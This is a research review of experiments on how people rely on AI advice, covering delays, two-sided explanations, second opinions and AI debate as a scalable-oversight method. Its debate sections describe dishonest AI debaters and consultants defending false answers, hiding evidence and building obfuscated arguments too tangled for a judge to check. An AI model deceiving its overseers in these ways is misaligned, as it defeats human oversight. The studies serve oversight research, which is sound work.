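Someone who answers before seeing the AI's advice may stay too close to their first answer. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people moved their forecasts on average about 40% of the way towards an AI's, and 44% of the way towards a human expert's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists moved their estimates about halfway towards an AI's, and that the AI influenced them more under time pressure. Moving partway is sensible if the person and the AI are about equally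 accurate and make different mistakes. If the AI is far more accurate, the person should move most of the way.

People may anchor most strongly on their first judgement when it most needs correcting. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people discounted advice more when it was further from their first judgement. In another study, however, clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it. Swaroop and colleagues also warn that experts, such as clinicians, may pay less attention to AI advice if they see it after working out their own answer.

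Giving an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. Noti and Chen examined data from an earlier experiment in which people's first estimates were more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases. After seeing the algorithm's estimate, people changed theirs for the worse in about a third of those cases.

People's first answers can also become less independent over time. In Noti and Chen's own experiment, people without advice estimated the risk as zero 10.5% of the time, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its advice almost stopped predicting zero, even in the estimates they made before seeing it. People who received selective advice predicted zero about as often as people without advice.

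Knowledgeable people can do much better. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) guessed first and then saw guesses, confidence scores and explanations from AI systems. Their first guesses were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%, with over-reliance at 1.7% and under-reliance at 3.9%. They most often changed their answers because AI systems agreed with each other, so answering first may be only part of the reason they did well.

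A designer could also avoid asking the same person to reconsider. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a procedure in which a person and an AI answer independently, and a second person decides between their answers if they disagree. The first person then can't cling to their answer or abandon it, but the procedure takes more labour.

### Better discrimination or lower acceptance

A delay could reduce over-reliance just by making people ignore the AI more. *Beyond AI advice* separates this from an improved ability to tell right advice from wrong. Let *h* be the accuracy of a person's first answers and *p* that of the AI. Let *s* be the person's relative AI reliance, and *f* the share of right first answers that the person gives up when the AI is wrong. If the person and the AI make their mistakes independently, the final score is

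*hp* + *h*(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *h*)*ps*.

If *h* is 60%, *p* is 80%, *s* is 80% and *f* is 60%, the person scores about 78%. If a delay halves both *s* and *f*, the score drops to 69%, even though over-reliance has halved. If the delay halves only *f*, the score rises to 82%.

The results of Buçinca and colleagues allow a rough test of whether forcing helped people tell the AI's correct answers from its mistakes or only made them accept fewer of its answers. If forcing had only made people ignore the AI on some meals at random, and they did as well on those meals as people without AI, they would have had to ignore it on about 46% of meals to raise their accuracy on the AI's mistakes from 8% to 27%. Their accuracy over all meals would then have fallen to about 50%, but it was 57%. By the same averages, agreement with the AI fell from 64% to 48% when it was wrong, but only from about 72%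 to 67% when it was right. Forcing therefore seems to have helped people tell correct answers from mistakes as well as making them accept fewer answers.

The results from the timed puzzles support the same conclusion. Over-reliance fell from 59% to 44% when people answered first. To get the same reduction by ignoring the AI at random, people would have had to ignore it on at least a quarter of puzzles. Their average score would then have fallen from 74% to about 68%, because people without AI averaged only 51% under time pressure. People who answered first scored 76%, but they also spent longer on each puzzle, which may account for some of the difference.

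Selective advice works differently, because the system shows the algorithm's estimate only when it is better than the person's own. Noti and Chen's participants adopted the estimate 72% of the time under this rule and 68% of the time when it appeared at random. They barely distinguished good advice from bad, so the improvement came mostly from when the system showed the advice.

The benefit of a delay also depends on how well people do the task without AI. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants without AI found the right ingredient for about half of the meals that the AI got wrong, so people who stopped to think had a fair chance of correcting it. On a task where unaided people are right 5% of the time, a delay would rarely help them correct the AI.

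## Experiments that show competing explanations

Competing explanations can give people a reason for doubt that they might not have found alone, such as the fact that Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was in chemistry, whereas a delay only gives them time to think. As with delays, it matters whether people who catch more of the AI's errors still accept its correct answers.

### Early experiments with fake reviews and disputed facts

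Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, used two AI models to spot fake hotel reviews. The main model was right about 87% of the time and the second about 79%. The models disagreed on only a tenth of the test reviews, and the researchers took all 20 reviews for the experiment from that tenth. The main model was wrong on eight of the 20 and the second model on the other 12.

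The 178 participants were in four groups. One group saw only the main model's prediction, and another also saw the words that supported it, highlighted in the review. A third group saw all this, then the second model's opposite prediction and that model's highlighted words. The last group saw words for and against the prediction, all from the main model.

People who saw the dissenting model accepted significantly fewer of the main model's wrong predictions than people who saw only the main model's supporting words. They also accepted fewer than people who saw one model's words for and against a prediction, so the extra highlighting alone doesn't explain the difference. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

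Reingold and colleagues conclude that dissent reduces over-reliance without reducing accuracy. However, on a real-or-fake question, each extra AI error that people catch gives them one more right answer, so their accuracy can stay the same only if they also reject one more of the AI's correct predictions. People seem to have lost about as much by rejecting more correct predictions as they gained by overriding wrong ones.

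Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowd workers, 16 in each of five groups, to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. Some participants saw ChatGPT's verdict and its explanation. Others saw two ChatGPT arguments side by side, one that the claim was true and one that it was false, without an overall verdict. Others saw ten paragraphs that a search system had picked from Wikipedia.

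The ChatGPT model was GPT-3.5, and its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims. Here is how often participants were right, depending on whether ChatGPT's verdict was right, even if they didn't see it:

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
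| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided ones significantly raised accuracy, by 21 points, when ChatGPT was wrong and significantly lowered it, by 14 points, when ChatGPT was right. By these figures, two-sided explanations would give better overall accuracy than one-sided ones only if ChatGPT were right less than 60% of the time. People were not significantly more accurate with two-sided explanations than with the Wikipedia paragraphs in either case, but the paragraphs took them about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

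The two-sided display both added an opposing argument and removed the verdict. The loss of the verdict, which was useful information, probably caused part of the drop on claims that ChatGPT got right. The quality of the false arguments may also have contributed. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT's argument for "true" repeated that he ranked third, and its argument for "false" put him fifth. Fifth was correct, but a reader who saw only these two statements could not have known that. Si and colleagues compare the display to a debate with a single turn. In a longer debate, each side could challenge the other's figure.

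### Two tests of evaluative AI

Removing the recommendation is central to Miller's proposal for evaluative AI, and two experiments in 2024 tested it with different results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) report the first in *Towards the New XAI*, and Kornowicz (2024) reports the second in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*.

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
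| Question | Is this house's price low, medium or high? | Does this person earn more than the median? |
| Facts about each case | 6 | 20 |
| AI's accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Evidence display | Charts for every option, visible from the start | Charts and text, behind one button for each side |
| Participants | 302 in the US, UK and Australia | 375 in Germany |
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 |
| Maximum bonus | £2 | £6 |

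Le and colleagues calculated the evidence with a measure called weight of evidence. For a fact *x* and a possible answer *h*, it is

log [P(*x* given *h*) / P(*x* given not *h*)].

Suppose 30% of low-priced houses are as old as the one in question, compared with 10% of other houses. The ratio is three, so its logarithm is positive and the house's age counts in favour of "low". A fact equally common in both groups has a weight of zero. If the facts are independent, their weights add up, and the total is how far the evidence should move the log odds of "low".

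One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for and against it. A second saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price range it referred to. The third saw the evidence for all three price ranges but no prediction. Participants divided 100 points between the ranges according to how likely they thought each was.

| What people saw | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions | Brier score |
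|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 0.290 |
| Evidence for a hidden prediction | 59% | 54% | 0.295 |
| Evidence for all three ranges | 76% | 53% | 0.267 |

The Brier score combines accuracy with confidence, and lower scores are better. Le and colleagues calculated it by squaring the difference between the probability a person gave their answer and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. People scored significantly better with evidence for all three ranges than with either alternative. A better score doesn't necessarily mean more right answers, because someone who is wrong with 40% confidence scores 0.16, while someone who is right with 55% confidence scores 0.20.

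The agreement rates are easier to interpret. People who saw a prediction agreed with right predictions only eight percentage points more often than with wrong ones, but the gap was 22 points when they saw evidence for every range. They improved by overriding more of the wrong predictions. Agreement with those fell by 21 points, while agreement with right predictions fell by seven.

In the second group, hiding the prediction alone cut agreement with wrong predictions by 20 points, to 54%, but it also cut agreement with right ones by 23 points. Evidence about the other price ranges let people recover most of those right answers. So removing the recommendation reduced over-reliance, and the competing evidence prevented most of the under-reliance that removing it would otherwise have caused.

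Kornowicz also found that many people could not easily read bar charts of the evidence in an early trial, so GPT-4o put the evidence into words as well. Participants estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median. Five groups saw different displays:

| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
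| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| AI's probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The AI alone scored 0.178, and answering 50% every time would score 0.250. The evaluative AI design, which put the evidence behind buttons, had the worst average, but the differences between the groups were not significant. There was therefore no gain to explain by people following right advice or overriding wrong advice.

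The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Kornowicz's third group saw the display most like Le and colleagues' successful one, with all the evidence at once and no recommendation. Their average score was 0.016 better than that of people who saw the evidence with the AI's probability. The corresponding difference in Le and colleagues' experiment was 0.023, although the two scores are not strictly comparable. Kornowicz could easily have missed an effect of that size, because each person's score depended on only four cases, which made scores vary more widely, and Kornowicz had planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect.

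The AI's accuracy probably mattered too, because hiding a recommendation does more harm when it is usually right. Le and colleagues chose houses so that the model was wrong on half of them. Kornowicz's model was right three times in four, and the people who saw only its probability did best on average.

Kornowicz attributes the disappointing result partly to people making limited use of the evidence. But 57 of the 91 people who had buttons for opening the evidence opened both sides for all four cases, and about half the group mentioned the AI when describing how they decided. Many people evidently opened the evidence without benefiting from it. Each case had 20 facts, ranging from part-time work to whether the person ate meat, so participants had much more to weigh than those in Le and colleagues' study.

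### Arguments for and against an answer

An interface can also keep the AI's answer on the screen and show arguments for and against it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They recruited people who had finished secondary school, expecting them to be able to follow an explanation but not solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight of the AI's answers in maths, physics and chemistry, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

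Five groups of 25 people saw an answer by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. One group saw only the answer. Three groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, or an explanation another model had written to defend the answer. The fifth group also saw reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a person accepts five answers and two are wrong, their false trust is 40%.

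| What people saw with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

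False trust needs careful interpretation because it depends on how often the AI is right. Here, accepting every answer would have given a false trust of 50%, and the best group was only nine points lower. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did here, false trust with two-sided explanations would be about 7%. The measure also leaves out right answers that people reject, so someone who accepted only one answer, which happened to be right, would have a false trust of zero.

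In a study by Palod and colleagues, people given reasoning traces could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as people given two-sided explanations. The first group accepted right answers 21.0 points more often than wrong ones, and the second group 20.8 points more often, which is why their accuracy was the same. The groups differed in how readily they accepted answers of either kind. These figures don't support the paper's claim that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

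Two-sided explanations, the summary and, very narrowly, the trace all led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, although the paper also describes two-sided explanations as the only format that did both. By Palod and colleagues' own measure, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, but they write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it.

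The paper reports no significance tests, and the groups were small, each making only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Even if those judgements were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 54.2% and 46.9% about 30% of the time. The results are compatible with two-sided explanations being clearly better than traces, clearly worse or no different.

Taken at face value, the results suggest that two-sided explanations led people to accept seven points more of the right answers and seven points fewer of the wrong ones than the bare answer did. The gain from traces came almost entirely from people following right advice. An auditor might therefore prefer the two-sided display, even though accuracy was the same with both. On problems that people said they could not solve, however, traces did slightly better on both accuracy and false trust. Overseers most need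 help with such problems, but these subgroups were even smaller than the full groups.

The arguments against an answer could also have been more useful. In one example, R1 had correctly solved an integral with a symmetry rule. The arguments against its answer included that someone might misapply the rule, forget a factor of one half or get a sign wrong. R1 had made none of these mistakes, and a reader who couldn't check the calculation learned only that it could have gone wrong. Other researchers have chosen the contrast to fit a mistake that the reader is likely to make, in order to teach the task.

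### Second opinions and split advice

Disagreement can affect people even when nobody gives a reason for it. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 crowd workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. All the workers saw the opinion of an AI that was right on 15 of the reviews. Three of the four groups also saw another crowd worker's opinion on every review. These second opinions agreed with the AI about 77% of the time in one group, 51% in another and 30% in the third.

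Second opinions reduced over-reliance in all three groups, and the effect was largest where they disagreed with the AI most. But they also increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. People overrode more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, as they appear to have done with Reingold and colleagues' dissenting model. They also took longer to decide and were more confident when they were right.

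The second opinions were often poor. A worker who agrees with the AI on 30% of reviews can be right on at most those 30% plus the 25% that the AI got wrong. The most contrary workers were therefore right at most 55% of the time, and much of the advice they disagreed with was correct. In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told participants that some of the second opinions came from another AI. The results were similar, so the effect depended on whether the opinions disagreed rather than on their supposed source.

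A third experiment, with 336 people, let some participants ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Lu and colleagues had hoped that people would ask less often when the AI was right. Those who asked at least once over-relied on the AI less than comparable people who had no second opinions, without under-relying more, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. Because people chose whether to ask, those who did may have been more careful in other ways.

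A single AI system can also give conflicting assessments of the same case. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. All participants saw the assessment based on both, and some also saw the two separate ones, which agreed on half of the cars. In each of these two groups, some participants also read a reason for each assessment.

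| What people saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With separate assessments and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The separate assessments made people significantly more likely to follow right advice, but significantly less likely to override wrong advice. Overall accuracy rose by about two points, which was not significant. Explanations raised accuracy by about three points, which was significant on the one-sided test that Mishra and colleagues had planned. This gain also came from following right advice, and explanations did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice. The AI was right on 75% of the cars, so all four groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted all its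 advice.

Showing people separate assessments of the photographs and specifications changed their decisions only when the two assessments agreed. People then followed the overall advice more, as though the agreement confirmed it. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Participants had little reason to suspect this, and in practice two sources that agree are often more reliable. But both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

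### Do people weigh both sides or ignore them?

When Reingold and colleagues' participants saw two conflicting arguments, they seem mostly to have decided that neither helped and gone back to their own opinion instead of comparing the two. After the main experiment, the researchers asked 45 people to judge the same hotel reviews without AI. They compared everyone's answers with the main model's predictions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

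Kappa was 0.12 for people without AI, who noticed some of the same signs of a fake review as the model did, and 0.34 for people who saw one explanation. For people who also saw the dissenting model, it was about the same as for people without AI, and these two groups' answers differed significantly on only one of the 20 reviews. One participant wrote, "I would consult the AI briefly, but then go with my own determination". A few others followed whichever model had highlighted more words.

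Two results from Si and colleagues' experiment together suggest that fact-checkers learned something from the arguments in two-sided explanations, rather than just ignoring ChatGPT on some claims. On claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people with two-sided explanations were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people with one-sided explanations and 49% for people with no help. If they had only ignored ChatGPT on some claims, their accuracy would have fallen between those of the other two groups. They also did better than people with no help on claims that ChatGPT got right, by 73% to 61%. With 16 people in each group, the difference between 56% and 49% could easily be chance.

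The difference may have arisen because ChatGPT's arguments contained facts, which people could compare with each other and with what they already knew. Highlighted words in a hotel review don't show why they make the review look fake. Si and colleagues found that 41.8% of people's comments about their decisions referred to one side being stronger, for example more logical. Another 26.9% referred to both sides reaching the same conclusion. When asked to refute a true claim, ChatGPT sometimes simply said that the claim was true, which revealed the answer. A newer model might defend the false side more skilfully, which would make two-sided explanations less useful. Raters who compare two rival AI answers, each with its own argument, could face the same difficulty.

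Le and colleagues asked a separate group of 95 people to explain each of their decisions. People who saw evidence for all three price ranges mentioned the evidence more often than people with the other displays, who relied more on their own view of the house. Some noticed that two ranges had almost equal support, and chose between them by giving more weight to the features they thought important. But careful weighing did not help when the evidence was misleading. For one house, all the evidence on "medium" was positive, while "high" had strong evidence against it. Everyone who saw this display chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

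## Experiments in which AI systems debate before a judge

Debate goes further than a two-sided explanation, because each side can reply to the other before the judge decides.

### The procedure and its central assumption

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. It works as follows:

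1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters answering a question about where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The debater for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't hear most of the possible arguments about beaches or weather. If both debaters are skilled, they will argue about the point that decides the question.

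A second example shows how a judge could check an answer that would take far too long to check directly. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below about a million and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

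Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe how far this could go. They model the judge as a procedure *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With one adviser, the judge can confirm an answer to question *q* if

there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts.

This covers the class NP, problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two debaters, the condition becomes

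there is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ … such that *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) accepts.

With enough turns, debate covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP.

The result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. With real debaters and judges, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test. They worry, for example, that people will side with whatever they already believe or will not understand the debate.

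The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it recognised 59.4% of digits. In the debate, two programs took turns revealing pixels, one to support the true digit and the other to support a false one. The honest program won against every possible false digit on 88.9% of images. When the dishonest program did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest one won only 74.4% of the time. The dishonest program could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. This restriction helped the honest program, and many later experiments have kept it.

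Most of those experiments differ from the proposal in two ways. Irving and colleagues wanted to use debate to train an AI that could then answer questions without one, but later researchers have mostly tested whether a judge who reads a debate picks the right answer. They have also usually told one debater to defend a wrong answer, whereas in the proposal both debaters can choose to tell the truth.

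### Why researchers compare debate with consultancy

In consultancy, the AI defends an answer chosen by the researchers, and that answer is wrong half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate, to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy also resembles everyday use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

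In consultancy experiments, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. An ordinary chatbot is usually right more often than that, and a judge who always believed one with 90% accuracy would score 90%. Debate can therefore beat consultancy and still do worse than trusting a good chatbot.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

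The early trials with people, which gave conflicting results, all used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about texts several thousand words long. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges one or two turns of written arguments for a right and a wrong answer, and found that the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy. The one-turn version is similar to the two-sided explanations of Si and colleagues, and to displays that Jain, Recchia and their colleagues have tried with raters.

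Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants, mostly university debaters, took turns debating and judging. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, so the two together could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round. The software marked each quotation as genuine. The judge decided when to end the debate and lost a few points for each extra round.

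Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story but used language models as debaters. For their main results, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a second model chose the most persuasive. They tested both people and language models as judges:

| Judges and debaters | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
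| Human judges, human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74% | 84% |
| Human judges, AI debaters (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges, AI debaters (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The results probably differ mainly because of what the judges could see. In the trials by Parrish and colleagues, judges could look at the text. When the story is hidden, a debater can win by quoting a passage that the judge couldn't otherwise find. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer from these studies that debate works partly by retrieving evidence, and that it may do less to help judges evaluate what they can already see. The later debates were also longer and the debaters more skilled, so the hidden story may not explain the whole difference.

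Khan and colleagues also found that choosing more persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Greater persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the right answer, but helped consultants more when they defended the wrong one. In the Bayes example's terms, it made a convincing argument better evidence in debate and worse evidence in consultancy.

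The judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' study suggest why. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater might have found. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled consultant would presumably do this better. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, they found no difference between debate and consultancy, which they thought might be because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deceiving or arguing.

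Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study did no better when they could question the debaters, but the judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. They were at least 75% confident in their answers to 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were correct. An overseer could accept these confident answers and send the rest for a closer check.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that all this depends on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

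*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models in place of human judges. Its tasks included mathematics, coding and logic problems, in which the debaters had no hidden text to draw on. Judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultants who were wrong half the time. But on tasks without hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

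### Judges who already hold a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 because people tend to have opinions about it already, whereas most have none about an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Participants judged each claim true or false before and after a three-round debate or consultancy. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

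| Judges' prior views | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream judges and sceptics, but the groups responded differently to consultancy. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while the difference for sceptics was 4.7 points and not significant. When a wrong consultant argued against a judge's right answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 40% of the time and sceptics kept it 61% of the time. Perhaps the sceptics also trusted the AI less.

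The consultancy figures also show how much the comparison depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. From the session counts, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions with a right consultant and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. If those rates held for an adviser that was right on 70% of claims, judges would score

0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37% ≈ 70%,

the same as after debate. With a more accurate adviser, consultancy would come out ahead. Debate is therefore most attractive for questions on which a single AI is often wrong, or on which nobody knows how often it is wrong.

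Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence than consultancy did. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50% sure" every time would have scored 0.25.

### A larger test with a newer debater

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people and a more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5. They chose ten scientific and technological topics most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, each pairing a true statement with a false one. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for instance that supersonic airliners never existed.

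Each participant chose between two statements, either read one debate about them or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The two debaters, both Claude Opus 4.5, each had three turns of up to 100 words. They had no access to a text that was hidden from the participants, and the participants saw no verified quotations.

| What participants did | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
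| Read a debate on the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

The improvement after debate was significant, but the result is weaker than it looks. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it. The group started below 50%, perhaps by bad luck, and its final score was not clearly better than guessing. The final gap between debate and consultancy was nine points, which chance alone would produce about a quarter of the time in groups this small.

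Other parts of the experiment strengthen the case for debate. Some participants read a debate and then discussed it in a group, either with other people or with two AI models. Reading the debate raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0% among those who later talked to people, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among those who later talked to AI models. Neither increase was significant on its own, but when these participants are combined with the first debate group, accuracy rose from roughly 48% to 59% across about 324 people. Debate probably helped, though people still chose the wrong statement about four times in ten.

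Group discussion after the debate did not significantly change accuracy. Combining people's separate answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Confident answers were again more likely to be right. Among people who read a debate on the same question and did not talk to AI models, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

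The test in the last row of the table comes closest of any in these trials to measuring independent understanding. After a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, for example, participants might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. The debate did not cover the accident, but someone who had learned that supersonic airliners existed could work out the more likely answer.

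Carro and colleagues' test does not establish their conclusion that the benefit transfers to related questions. Participants were right 58.4% of the time on the related question, with a confidence interval from 49% to 67%. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value against guessing was 1.0. Carro and colleagues also point out that this group did about as well as people who answered the question under debate. The difference was 0.8 points, but its confidence interval ran from −15.0 to +13.3, so the benefit might carry over completely or not at all.

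Even a clear gain on this test would show only that people had learned a fact about the topic and could apply it minutes later, not that they had become better at spotting a misleading argument. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

### When AI judges benefit

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI models as judges. These are some of the results for models that simply answered before and after reading a debate:

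| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were significant. Most of the models could probably already recall many of the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate and it could still mislead them. The researchers also instructed models to start from a true or false belief about the topic, again with mixed results. Given a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers told the models to keep their assigned view but also to revise it for good reasons, so these figures may partly reflect how each model balanced the two instructions.

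Requiring a panel of AI judges to agree could make it less accurate. In three-judge panels made up of copies of one model, this requirement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority on these panels gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels with different models and personas, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

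Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions that predict when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model solved a coding or logic problem and defended its solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. The judge saw both the problem and the solution, so the debaters had no hidden evidence. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its solution without a critic. This comparison is fairer than ordinary consultancy because no model has to defend an answer it has identified as wrong.

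The critic helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected right ones at roughly the same rate. The critic therefore made these judges better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, whereas Reingold and colleagues' dissenting model seems to have increased doubt in general. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge often summarised the critic's objections without checking them.

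A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable, so a full debate may often be unnecessary, at least for problems whose solutions a judge can check. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and described the condition for a benefit as a minimum level of capability in the judge. The original study had five pairings, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the judge's capability from that of the critic's advantage over the judge.

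### Arguments too tangled to check

Debate could fail even with an attentive judge if the dishonest side makes its argument too complicated for anyone to find the flaw. Barnes described this problem, known as an obfuscated argument, in 2020. Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent knows that the conclusion is false but cannot tell which step is wrong. If the opponent guesses, the judge will have a 99% chance of checking a sound step and siding with the dishonest debater.

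The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. In the prime-number example, the opponent could always find the false half by counting. On a harder question, counting might take longer than any computer could manage, so refuting the lie would be harder than telling it.

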